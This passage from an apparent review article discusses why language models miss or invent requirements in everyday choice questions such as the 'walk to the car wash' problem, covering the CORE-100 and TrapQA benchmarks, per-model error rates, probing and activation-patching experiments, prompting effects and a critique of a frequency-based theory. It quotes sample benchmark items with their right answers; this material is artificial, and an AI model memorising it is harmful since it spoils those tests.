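All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The surface cue can't explain the first kind of error, because the models rejected the nearby, cheap or quick option when it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on a test with only the first column, but it ranked fourth on both versions combined.

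The models still did worst on questions like the original one, in which something had to be at the destination. They answered 73% of these correctly, compared with 92% to 100% of questions with other kinds of requirement. The average model answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Li and colleagues tested the versions available in July 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

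A larger but less controlled set of questions gives more direct evidence that the cue matters. Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 of its scenarios with strong, medium and weak cues, keeping the requirement the same. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

### Everyday choices in TrapQA

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that such errors come from frequent associations in training text. They tested models on two question sets, together called TrapQA.

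GPT wrote the first set of 500 everyday questions, each with two options. The ideas for tempting wrong answers came from strong associations in a database of the first words people thought of when given a cue word.

In one question, a trailer's clearance tag is ready, and a tester is waiting at a pad to pull the trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery. The owner asks whether to tow the trailer to the pad or walk there without it. The right answer is to tow it, because the tester needs the trailer there to check the battery. The mention of a tag makes the trip sound like an errand to collect paperwork, and at least one model chose walking.

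Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and the chat version of DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

The models often failed on the same questions. DeepSeek missed 182 of the 211 questions that at least one of the four models missed. It answered the other 29 correctly, so at least 52 of Claude's 81 errors were on questions that DeepSeek also missed. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 29 shared errors would be expected. The models may have followed the same cues, or some of the questions may be unclear. Human scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none.

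These error rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Hu and colleagues made their test harder by discarding questions in which the requirement was too explicit or the wrong answer wasn't tempting, but they don't describe selecting questions because a model had failed them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* limited its set of 1,145 questions to ones that made a strong model fail. If the model noticed the problem too easily, a program rewrote the question to hide the problem better. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of these traps, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, avoided 8.8%. The researchers stress that they built the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

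The tempting answer is also wrong in every TrapQA question, so all the questions are cue-inconsistent. A model that always rejected the tempting answer would score 100%, and the CORE-100 results suggest that some models tend to do this. Hu and colleagues also illustrate their theory with the car-wash question and refer to an appendix for the experiment, but the appendix doesn't contain one.

### Knowing a fact without using it

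The second TrapQA set has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each question, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them.

One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. Hu and colleagues separately asked a model whether each man had won, to test whether it had learned the deciding facts.

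| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Errors when both facts known, less reasoning | Errors when both facts known, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 34.5% | 6.0% |

In between 36% and 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Lucky guesses can't account for most of these. One separate question has the answer "yes" and the other "no", so a model that guessed would get both wrong as often as both right, however much it preferred "yes". With less reasoning, Claude got both wrong for only 25 pairs, but it made 424 errors where it had got both right.

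When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no error rate was above 3.4%, and six of the eight were zero. So the models could compare the facts when the prompt included them. With only the names, they had to recall the right fact without being asked for it. Trouble with negation may also have contributed, because the deciding fact was often something the right person had not done. The ranking of the models is less reliable, since Gemini wrote the questions and also did best on them.

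Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal states of two open models whether a requirement applied. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but their predictions correlated only weakly with the models' answers.

However, the classifiers may have been detecting differences in wording. The questions came from an earlier set, and when Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs from it, only four differed by a small enough edit to count as minimal. A second experiment is more convincing. Li, Krishnan and Padman copied the internal state from a version of the question that stated the requirement into the model as it processed the original. This strongly shifted Qwen3-14B towards the right answer and had little effect on questions where the requirement was absent. It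 had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, so the explanation may differ between models.

### Does longer reasoning help?

More reasoning greatly reduced Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on the scientist questions, but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The evidence is mixed for practical choices. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response mentioned that you might need to drive the car into the car wash, but its answer was still to walk.

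What a model reasons about seems to affect its answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried the car-wash question 20 times per prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bare question never produced the answer "drive". Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the share of "drive" answers to 30%, while telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%. That instruction probably helped because it made the model state the goal before choosing. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 0 times out of 20 inside one longer prompt and 6 times out of 20 inside another, both of the kind that companies use in their products.

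Neither study included a version without the requirement, so the instruction may just have made the models more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested for this with three prompts on four models, including "think step by step" and a request to list the necessary conditions. They measured the gap between the two columns of the CORE-100 table, where a larger gap is better. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably widened it, by 4 points. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply requirements that were absent 31 points more often.

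Li, Krishnan and Padman reported much worse harm from reasoning. When they switched on extended thinking in four models, accuracy on questions without the requirement fell to 22% or less. But they used another model, Qwen3-32B, to grade the answers. In an audit by Li and colleagues, a GPT-5.4 grader given the requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement no longer applied. If the Qwen grader made the same mistake, especially on long answers that mentioned the requirement only to dismiss it, grading errors could explain much of the drop.

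### When frequent associations win

Hu and colleagues' theory describes a contest between two paths from a question to an answer. In the car-wash question, one path leads from "50 metres" to "walk" and the other from "car wash" to "drive". Each path has a prior, which depends on how often its cue and task appeared together in the training text. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds of the walking path = ratio of the priors × ratio of how well the question fits each path

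Suppose the walking path appears 20 times as often in the text as the driving path. If the question fits both paths equally well, the odds are 20 to 1 for walking. If the question fits the driving path 50 times better, the odds become 50 to 20 for driving.

The theorem assumes that the second ratio is 1, that is, that once the question has brought up the two cues, nothing else in it changes the balance between them. The more frequent path then wins almost by definition. The theorem therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to show, which is whether the question can outweigh a frequent association in a model.

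Hu and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which the question can raise or lower the weight of each path by up to a factor *B*. The frequent path is then sure to win only if its prior is more than *B*² times the other path's, or more than 100 times if *B* = 10. Nobody has measured *B* or the ratio of the priors.

The evidence suggests the strong assumption is wrong in general. Training frequencies are the same however long a model reasons, yet Claude's errors on the scientist questions fell by about three-quarters when it reasoned more. In Li and colleagues' distance test, changing the errand from coffee to a car wash divided the odds of recommending walking by at least 7 in every model. This isn't a direct test of the assumption, though, because the two questions contain different cues.

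Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when the two cues often appeared together in training, because a model can then learn which one matters. This exception is reasonable, but the theory is consistent with both right and wrong answers until someone measures how often the cues appeared together.

In every setting, every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. If models simply preferred whatever they had read about most, they should have made more errors in those cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by a person's association with a particular award, university or job, not by fame in general. That could be true, but they would need to count those associations to test it.

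They say they didn't measure frequencies in any model's training text, so the link from these errors to reporting bias is an inference. The word associations behind the everyday questions don't supply the missing evidence, because they record what people think of rather than what they write.

Researchers could test the link on an open model whose training text is searchable. For many errands, they could count how often the text mentions walking short distances and how often it mentions taking the necessary object along, then check whether the model's errors follow the counts. They should also compare the base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The models in Wunderlich's test often defended walking as a way to save fuel and protect the environment, and may have learned to give such advice in later training.
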